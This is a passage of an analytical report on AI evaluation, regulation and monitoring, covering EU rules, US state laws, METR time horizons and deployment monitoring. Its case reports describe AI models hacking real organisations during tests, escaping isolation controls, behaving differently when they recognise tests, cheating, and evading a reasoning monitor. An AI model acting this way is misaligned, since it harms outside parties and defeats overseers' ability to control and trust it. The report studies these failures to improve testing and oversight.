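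Each company chooses its own limits. Wren's developer might set a tier's limit at the model breaking into half of a set of practice networks without help, while a competitor might set it at 80% of an easier set. Both limits are measurable, but nobody could use them to compare the two companies. A common limit would be easier to enforce, but it would require a shared test, which would raise the same problems of secrecy and comparison that came up in the dispute over perplexity.

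Companies must add a safety margin to account for weak elicitation, future improvements and safeguards that fail. A margin of two or three points could be too small, since removing the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised the leading system's score by more than 11 points.

### Monitoring after release

The Code is less specific about monitoring. Companies must gather information about the model's abilities, behaviour and effects until they withdraw it from the market. They can collect user feedback, pay people to report flaws, watch public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, or analyse usage records in ways that protect privacy. Appendix 3 applies to evaluations in the full assessment, so ordinary monitoring doesn't have to meet its requirements.

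These methods are good for finding new kinds of failure, which a fixed benchmark would miss, but much worse at measuring how often a failure happens. If reports about Wren double between January and June, Wren may have become less safe, or it may have twice as many users. An auditor would need tens of thousands of graded cases to detect a small rise in a rare failure, and the Code doesn't require a company to collect them.

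Outside evaluators partly make up for this. Companies must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Companies can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from these access requirements too.

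The most precise requirements in the safety chapter are the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, perhaps because it is easier to agree on a deadline than on what makes a test good. After a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

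### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers available when discussions are not enough.

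The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She didn't mention sample sizes or elicitation, though the requests may have covered them.

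Binding rules also apply when the Commission tests a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, it can demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access as the company's staff have, or more. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would track the Commission's use of the model, which should help keep test questions secret from the company.

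Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must also check their independence by considering shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A consultancy that tested Wren for its developer in the spring might therefore struggle to be appointed to test it for the Commission in the autumn. But the regulation's chapter on evaluations covers only access and the independence and selection of experts, and sets no standard for how many tests to run or how accurate they must be.

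The Commission may not be able to do many evaluations itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The leaders of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

In the first difficult cases, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Code covers development before release, but it can't extend the law it is based on.

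By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and how their risk assessments had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

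That criticism seems fair. A company can say in a report that its elicitation is state of the art, and the AI Office will have trouble disputing this unless it tests the model or studies the full records. Still, four months is a short time to judge a new regulator, and much of its work with companies is confidential.

### How much testing can a regulator demand?

The EU can't require every AI test that might be useful, because the principle of proportionality is binding in EU law. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI testing. A measure must be suitable, meaning reasonably effective at achieving a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well; and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

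Suppose a regulator wants to know which models would help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. One option is an automated benchmark that costs €10,000 per model. It catches 99% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 40% of safe ones, because many models can state the relevant facts without being able to help a novice much. The other is a human uplift study that costs €500,000. It catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones. It misses some dangerous models because the participants run out of time.

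Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The regulator could require either test alone, or the benchmark first and the study only for models that the benchmark flags. The results below assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| Requirement | Dangerous models caught (of 100) | Safe models wrongly flagged (of 900) | Average cost per model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark only | 99 | 360 | €10,000 |
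| Uplift study for every model | 90 | 45 | €500,000 |
| Benchmark, then study if flagged | 89 | 18 | €239,500 |

The benchmark alone would be a poor basis for blocking releases because about four in five of the models it flags are safe. It is much better for deciding which models need further study. The combined plan catches almost as many dangerous models as studying every model, with fewer false alarms and at less than half the cost. A company could therefore argue that requiring the study for every model is unnecessary.

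The regulator could reply that the plans are not equally effective, because the combined one misses about one additional dangerous model. The argument is then about balancing cost against benefit. Studying every model costs about €260 million more in total and catches about 0.9 additional dangerous models, or roughly €290 million for each one. Whether that is excessive depends on how much damage a dangerous model would do, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

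The example also depends heavily on the benchmark's 99% detection rate. If a fault in the answer-reading script made the benchmark miss 20 of the 100 dangerous models, the combined plan would catch only 72, because the study would never examine those 20. A cheap test needs high internal validity if it decides which models get the expensive one.

This points to a weakness in the Code. It requires a full assessment before release whatever the lighter tests show, but between releases the result of a lighter test may be a company's main reason to look more closely. Lighter tests are exempt from Appendix 3. A sensible rule would keep them short and cheap but still require companies to check for basic faults, such as unreadable answers.

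Mougán and colleagues note that regulators have some discretion in complex cases but lack an established method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. Without one, they may demand too little or too much. The calculation above could be part of such a method, but the error rates of real AI evaluations are mostly unknown. Measuring them would mean running cheap and expensive tests on the same models and comparing the results.

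### Voluntary advice from RAND, NIST and the international network

Other official and expert guidance explains in more detail how to run a test, but it is voluntary. *Preliminary Suggestions for Rigorous GPAI Model Evaluations* (Paskov, Byun and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, organises its advice around internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which the EU Code also requires. It covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation, and draws on fields with long experience of experiments, such as psychology and economics.

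Most of their specific advice is for benchmarks and human uplift studies, though some applies to other methods. A company could use the advice to work out what the Code's general terms mean in practice. The advice is preliminary and voluntary, so a company that ignored part of it would not necessarily be breaking the Code.

NIST's draft guidance of January 2026, NIST AI 800-2, is narrower. It covers automated benchmarks, from choosing a test that suits the evaluator's objective to analysing and reporting the results, but excludes red-teaming by people and human uplift studies. It could therefore improve only part of the evidence for the executives deciding whether to release Wren. Even for benchmarks, it leaves repeated runs optional, which the Princeton researchers objected to.

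NIST followed this in August 2026 with another draft, TEVV-Athlon. TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST also has a testing programme, AITE, in which developers don't see the questions in advance. NIST is not a regulator, so its guidance is compulsory only if a law, a contract or another agency requires it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document in July 2026. Its advice on prompts depends on whether the evaluator is comparing two models or finding the most that one model can do. The network's members include governments, but its advice does not bind them or the companies they test. The EU Code requires strong elicitation for release decisions but has no corresponding rule for fair comparisons, which are outside its scope.

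### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have binding laws for large AI developers. The laws mostly concern disclosure and outside checks, and leave the choice of tests to the developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm, such as more than 50 people harmed or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but developers still have to decide which test score indicates such a risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger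 of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. For a cyber incident covered by all three sets of rules, the EU Code would generally allow five days and California 15.

Illinois goes further on audits with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much these audits add will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework could find that Wren's developer ran every test it had promised, without finding out whether any of those tests worked.

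## Case reports of tests run before release

Finding out whether a company's tests worked requires examining individual tests closely, as a medical case report examines a single patient. Several such reports on AI tests appeared in 2025 and 2026. They are poor evidence of how often tests go wrong, but they include details that no checklist covers, such as a misconfigured network.

### Zero Energy

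AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed when told to break into a simulated company network without human help. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after their release.

An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, contained a weak route that the designers had planted. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy is better defended and has no planted route. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

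Leaving out the planted route makes the test more like a real attack, but then nobody knows in advance whether the test can be solved. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were weak or the task was impossible. The other two models' successes showed that the task was possible, so the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, are evidence that it was weaker.

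| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. That is enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually do this. The two Astra models can be distinguished by their time and cost figures, but not by their success rates.

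The network took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had expected it to remain difficult for much longer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news reports compared passing a test with building one when they said that a model had done in five hours what took people five months. The five-hour run was also the fastest of the 12.

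AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. On 17 November OpenAI published the model's system card, a launch document about its abilities and risks, and rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. The AISI results came early enough to affect those choices. However, OpenAI had said before releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out a Critical rating for that model, so AISI may have confirmed a decision the company was already likely to make.

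### What the setup error weakens

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This was the right choice for finding out what the models can do, since an attacker might get around the safeguards or steal a model. The results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, and measuring that would require a separate test of the safeguards.

The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. This matters a good deal because the median attack took 15 hours, and a security team would have had that long to notice it. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. According to Thesis9, AISI says this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

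The setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started out like an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating mainly under the second criterion. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before.

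The error weakens the claim "from start to finish", because the test didn't show whether the models could have got in from outside, how often they would have succeeded or how long it would have taken. The median times and costs leave out that first stage, so they may be too low for an attacker who starts without access. AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities is true only for an attacker who already has a foothold.

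Other conclusions still hold. The models had to find their own way through a hardened network in which nobody had left them a route. If all three models had the same head start, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds, because Sol failed even with it. Real attackers often get their first foothold by stealing a password or deceiving an employee, so a model that can do the rest is still dangerous. AISI seems justified in saying that its results support the rating, though they would not be enough to establish it alone. AISI will test the two starting points separately in its next version of the network.

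There is less evidence for the first criterion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, includes a test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Meeting either criterion is enough for a Critical rating, so these results don't contradict AISI. GPT-6 Astra did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones, which shows that the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. A company that set its limit at "the model can solve Medium challenges" might be using a stricter test than it intended.

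Executives choosing safeguards for a model like Wren would probably want strong ones whether or not it can get in from outside. The same error could matter more to a hospital deciding whether to spend its money on keeping intruders out or on catching them once inside, because the hospital needs the information that the error removed.

### Tests that reached the real internet

A much more serious setup error occurred in tests of Anthropic's Claude models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

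Other organisations had related failures with different causes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test in which the testers had deliberately given it access. A check for open connections would have caught the fault in the Anthropic exercises but would not have helped in the other two cases.

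The exercises had poor internal validity. Each was supposed to measure whether Claude could find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine, but once Claude could reach the internet, the result also depended on what it found there. The instructions made this worse because they didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. One model assumed that a real company with the same name as the fictional target was part of the exercise, and attacked it.

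Anthropic was slow to find all four incidents. It first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and reported three incidents in July. That search missed some other runs with internet access, including the January run that was the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. A developer with a reliable list of which test environments had internet access would have far less to search.

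Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. Its July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them mostly as operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September the company had concluded that Claude was also at fault, because the models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real but interpreted it in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

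None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had warned of misbehaviour this severe, and more tests of the same kind might not have helped. The three incidents reported in July involved only six of roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500, because the situation that produced them was rare. When Anthropic rebuilt the main features of that situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic had never given Claude an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A few runs of such an exercise would have revealed more than another 100,000 ordinary runs.

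### When a model thinks it is being tested

The incidents also show why it matters that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose Wren takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of the cases it believes are real and 1% of the cases it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Customers will get a rate close to 5%, because Wren nearly always takes their requests to be real. A larger sample will only give the testers a more precise estimate of the 1.4% rate.

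A simulated test can also overstate how often a model would cause harm in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The rate with real systems could therefore be much lower. It could also be similar, if the models tend to reason their way to the false conclusion that real systems are simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic is cautious about what the figure implies for real use, and an executive who had promised to hold back any model with a rate above 10% could not tell from it whether to hold these models back.

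The models' own statements don't settle the question. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original incident after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

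Testers can change only the signs of realism in a task and compare how often the model misbehaves. This is better than asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test. If the rate doesn't change, recognising the test probably matters little for that behaviour. If it does, the testers at least know the direction of the error. The method can't cover every possible sign, and some models may pick up on cues the testers haven't noticed.

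*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports a pre-release test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside organisations during a cybersecurity exercise, as other models had. For safety, language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could affect a real system. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It may be more willing to attack, or it may be better at recognising a simulation and so give less weight to the consequences. A release team should take the first possibility seriously, but the higher rate alone can't rule out the second.

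A model that recognizes a test of ability may also do worse on purpose to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring. The evaluator METR looked for this when it tested GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

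That was a sensible use of the evidence METR had, but later incidents make it less reassuring. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better.

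### METR's time horizons

A test can also become less useful because models improve faster than people can write harder questions. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In a simple version of the calculation, a model with a horizon of h has a chance p of completing a task that takes a person time t, where

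log[p/(1 − p)] = β(log₂ h − log₂ t).

The number β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 50% of the time on tasks as long as its horizon and about 27% of the time on tasks twice as long.

The estimate is most reliable when the model passes some long tasks and fails others. The tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Suppose Wren now completes 90% of the eight-hour tasks. The formula puts its horizon at about 37 hours if β is 1 and about 70 hours if β is 0.7. Nobody has given Wren a task of either length, so the estimate depends almost entirely on an assumption about tasks that aren't in the test.

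METR responded by writing longer tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best public model would reach 100 hours in about seven months. Having two people attempt each of 50 100-hour tasks would take 10,000 hours of skilled work, or about five years of one person's time, before METR tested any model.

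The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in METR's human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently off by as much as one person differs from another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anything from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which might affect the trend as well.

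Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale. Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, he found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading the horizons together with plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI.

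Most of this matters little to a researcher who wants to know whether progress is speeding up, but a release decision depends on how capable the model is. When the best models failed most tasks longer than an hour, METR could use a low horizon as evidence that a model could not carry out long, dangerous projects. A score near the top of the test shows that a model can do at least that much, but does not rule out that it can do more.

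METR has also added open-ended tasks, on which success is harder to judge. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks leave more room for scores to improve, but the scores depend on a few people's opinions, so outsiders would find them harder to reproduce than scores from an automatic check.

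Evaluators can also study what happens inside a company instead of running a benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Newsroom America, it concluded that AI might be doubling the pace. This is closer to what decision-makers want to know than any time horizon, but outsiders can hardly check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

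### What evaluation reports leave out

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Most evaluation reports give readers less information. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues checked evaluation reports for six kinds of context: who the evaluators were, what they set out to examine, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Reporting varied widely, and most reports omitted important context such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

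These gaps can change what a result means. If an evaluator finds no dangerous abilities in Wren, a reader needs to know whether the evaluator had three weeks with an unfiltered version or an afternoon with the public one. The evaluator's background matters most when a test finds nothing, because an expert attacker's failure is much better evidence that the ability is absent than a beginner's. Conflicts of interest are a particular concern when the developer pays for the test and can refuse to hire the same evaluator again.

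AISI's account of Zero Energy covers access well, reporting when GPT-6.2 Astra was tested, that the safeguards were off and what went wrong with the setup. It gives less information about the evaluators. The summary page for AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), credits a team without naming its members. This is a smaller gap for a government institute with a public record than it would be for an unknown consultancy.

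Anthropic's assessment describes its methods and earlier mistakes in unusual detail, but the company was evaluating its own models. It has therefore agreed to an investigation by METR, which will have access to more records and to employees who are free to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, twice the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

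### What a few published cases can't establish

These cases can't show how often tests before release go wrong, because the decision to publish a test may depend on its result. Suppose evaluators run 40 such tests in a year, four of them with serious faults. If they publish all four faulty tests and four of the others, half of the published tests will be faulty, compared with 10% of all the tests. If they instead publish the 36 sound tests and only one faulty one, the published share will be less than 3%. Both kinds of selection are plausible, since surprising failures attract attention and companies can withhold embarrassing or commercially sensitive results.

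These cases can't be used to compare companies fairly. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, though it plans to test others. Anthropic published a long account of its own failures, so a company that had never searched its records for similar failures would look safer.

It is even harder to tell whether the tests improved any decision. That would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without AISI's results, or what happened after similar models were released with and without such tests. Regulators could collect some of this evidence by asking companies to record their planned release conditions before an outside evaluation begins, and again after seeing the results.

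Still, one well-documented case can disprove a general claim. However many tests were run in total, these four incidents show that telling a model "this is a simulation" is not enough to make a hacking test safe, and that a developer's audits before release can miss severe misbehaviour.

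## Evidence from AI systems in use

Anthropic found its four hacking incidents by searching records of its models' past actions, after its tests had given no warning. A company can search the records of a released model in the same way, and it will have much more to look through because users put a model into situations that no tester thought of.

Many people in the field call the difference between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary on an OECD website, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for two causes of the gap: test scores can be inflated, and test conditions can differ from real ones. Measuring the gap requires observing the system in use.

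Tests still have advantages over observation. A tester can give two models exactly the same request, whereas an observer has to wait for a user to make it and can't know how another model would have answered. Testers can also ask for something dangerous without anyone getting hurt, and they get their results before release, while an observer may learn of a failure only because it has already done harm.

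Methods for observing AI systems are less developed than methods for testing them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts. Workshop participants complained that they lacked standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure.

### Incident reports and samples of conversations

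An incident report describes one event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. A single report can prove that a failure is possible, and it often helps engineers fix the cause. It can't show how common the failure is, because it leaves out all the times the system worked.

Incident totals have the same weakness. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Heavier use of AI and changes in reporting may explain part of the rise. If the share of incidents that reached the index rose from 10% to 15%, the total would have grown by half without any more harm. Williams and Scurrell consider the totals severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents.

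Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures. Some harms never become incidents. If Wren suggested slightly lower salary demands to women than to men, for example, no user would see anything wrong in her own conversation.

A random sample of real conversations would reveal that pattern and give the company a failure rate. Suppose Wren has a million conversations a month, and an automatic grader flags 10,000 of them as possible failures. Staff read 500 of the flagged conversations and find that 40% are real failures, which suggests about 4,000 in the flagged group. They also read 500 of the other 990,000 and find none. By the rule of three, those 990,000 could contain up to about 5,900 failures. A company that reads only what its grader flags may therefore miss more than half of its failures.

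Reading conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, and staff often can't tell what a user intended or whether an answer was right. If Wren wrongly tells a customer that his warranty covers rust, the mistake may go unnoticed until he makes a claim.

User feedback is cheaper but more biased. One workshop participant said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that feedback buttons and incident logs can also suffer from survivorship bias, because people who give up on a product stop leaving records. Suppose Wren succeeds 95% of the time for nine in ten customers and 50% of the time for the rest, for an average of 90.5%. If the badly served customers leave, the average rises to 95% even though Wren hasn't improved.

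### Repeated tests and drift

Drift is a change over time in how well a system performs or in the requests it receives. Companies often look for it by running the same test repeatedly. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the score should come from the system, the grader, leaked questions or chance.

However, a fixed test can't detect a change in the users. The overall failure rate is the sum of w × f over all types of request, where w is the type's share of requests and f is its failure rate. Suppose Wren fails on 1% of English requests and 5% of Portuguese ones. In January 10% of requests are in Portuguese, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. By June the product has become popular in Brazil and the Portuguese share is 40%, which raises the overall rate to 2.6%. A fixed test with January's mix would give 1.4% both times.

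A sample of real conversations would show the rise but not its cause. The company can look for the cause by applying January's language shares to June's failure rate for each language. If the result is still 1.4%, the rise came from a change in the users rather than in Wren, and the company should improve Wren's Portuguese. If the adjusted rate has also risen, the company should check the latest update for a fault. The adjustment works only for differences that the company has recorded. If Portuguese speakers have also started asking harder questions, for example, the company would wrongly attribute the extra failures to Wren.

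Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. After several false alarms, staff may ignore a real one. Cutting the weekly chance to 0.1% lowers the yearly chance to about 5%, but the company then needs a larger test to detect the same decline.

### When records kept for the law become evidence

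Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the records companies must keep by law often can't support comparisons between systems, even when the records look comparable and every entry is accurate.

Reports on driverless cars show how hard it can be to compare AI systems in use. California has required companies that test these cars to report their mileage and "disengagements", which are occasions when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will probably report fewer disengagements than one that tests in the middle of San Francisco. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more than a less careful one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between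 them.

Crash reports in a federal reporting system don't include the miles driven, several reports can describe the same crash, and some companies have better information about their crashes than others. A company whose cars record every bump could look worse than one that learns of crashes only through complaints.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before operating records can support a comparison. It covers five possible mismatches between the records and the claim. Suppose Wren's maker reported 12 cases of dangerous medical advice last year, a rival reported 30, and Wren's maker now advertises its product as safer.

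| Mismatch | How the claim could be wrong | What the company should state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The law covers only cases that led to injury, so most dangerous answers don't count | What "safer" means, and why reported cases measure it |
| Exposure | The rival answered far more medical questions | How many medical questions each product answered |
| Domain | Wren serves clinics, while the rival serves the public | Which users and uses the claim covers |
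| Capture | The rival searches its logs for failures, while Wren's maker waits for complaints | How each company finds and classifies cases |
| Governance | Wren's maker chose the comparison and holds the data | Who had access to the data and who checked the analysis |

The exposure row alone could reverse the conclusion. If Wren answered one million medical questions and the rival answered five million, Wren had 12 reported cases per million and the rival had six.

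The company that runs a system usually has the best data on it and the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues would let companies take part in the analysis, since outsiders often can't do it without their data. They want companies to disclose their methods, and independent groups to repeat the work where possible. They also want companies to decide before launch what to record. If Wren's maker never logged which questions were medical, it may be unable to calculate the number later.

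The contract is a conceptual proposal that Lin and colleagues did not try on real data. It also doesn't set a standard for how closely two groups of users must match, so two analysts could fill in the same contract and still disagree about the claim. An auditor would find it most useful for rejecting weak claims, because a company that can't fill in one of the rows hasn't supported its comparison. NIST still lists how monitoring should relate to auditing as an open question.

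### Field trials: ARIA and FRAME

In a field trial, researchers recruit people to use a system and study what happens. The researchers know who took part and what each person was trying to do, which logs often don't show. But the participants may not be typical users, and they may behave differently when nothing is at stake.

NIST ran a small trial of this kind called ARIA 0.1, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. NIST sent each application a fixed list of prompts, had red-teamers try to make it break its rules, and had ordinary people use it. Trained annotators then assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

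NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. Each application had a different task, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

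The trip planner and the TV guide looked less risky with fixed prompts than in the field test, and the meal planner looked much riskier. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the field scores include users' opinions and some extra questions for annotators. On the five annotator questions used in both tests, the trip planner's average rises from 0.7 with fixed prompts to 2.1 in the field and the TV guide's rises from 2.3 to 2.9, while the meal planner's falls from 6.3 to 2.8. These changes are in the same directions as those in the full scores, though the TV guide's is small.

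The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. The meal planner had only eight, including awkward requests such as a Fourth of July barbecue for someone with coeliac disease and one that was "the more raw, the better". Most people who want a recipe ask for something easier. The trip planner had five, mostly simple questions about a weekend in Baltimore.

In these examples, an application's overall score equals the highest of its three scores. This is a cautious choice for a release decision, but it means the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from eight prompts that no ordinary user wrote. The scores also lack margins of error, which NIST plans to add.

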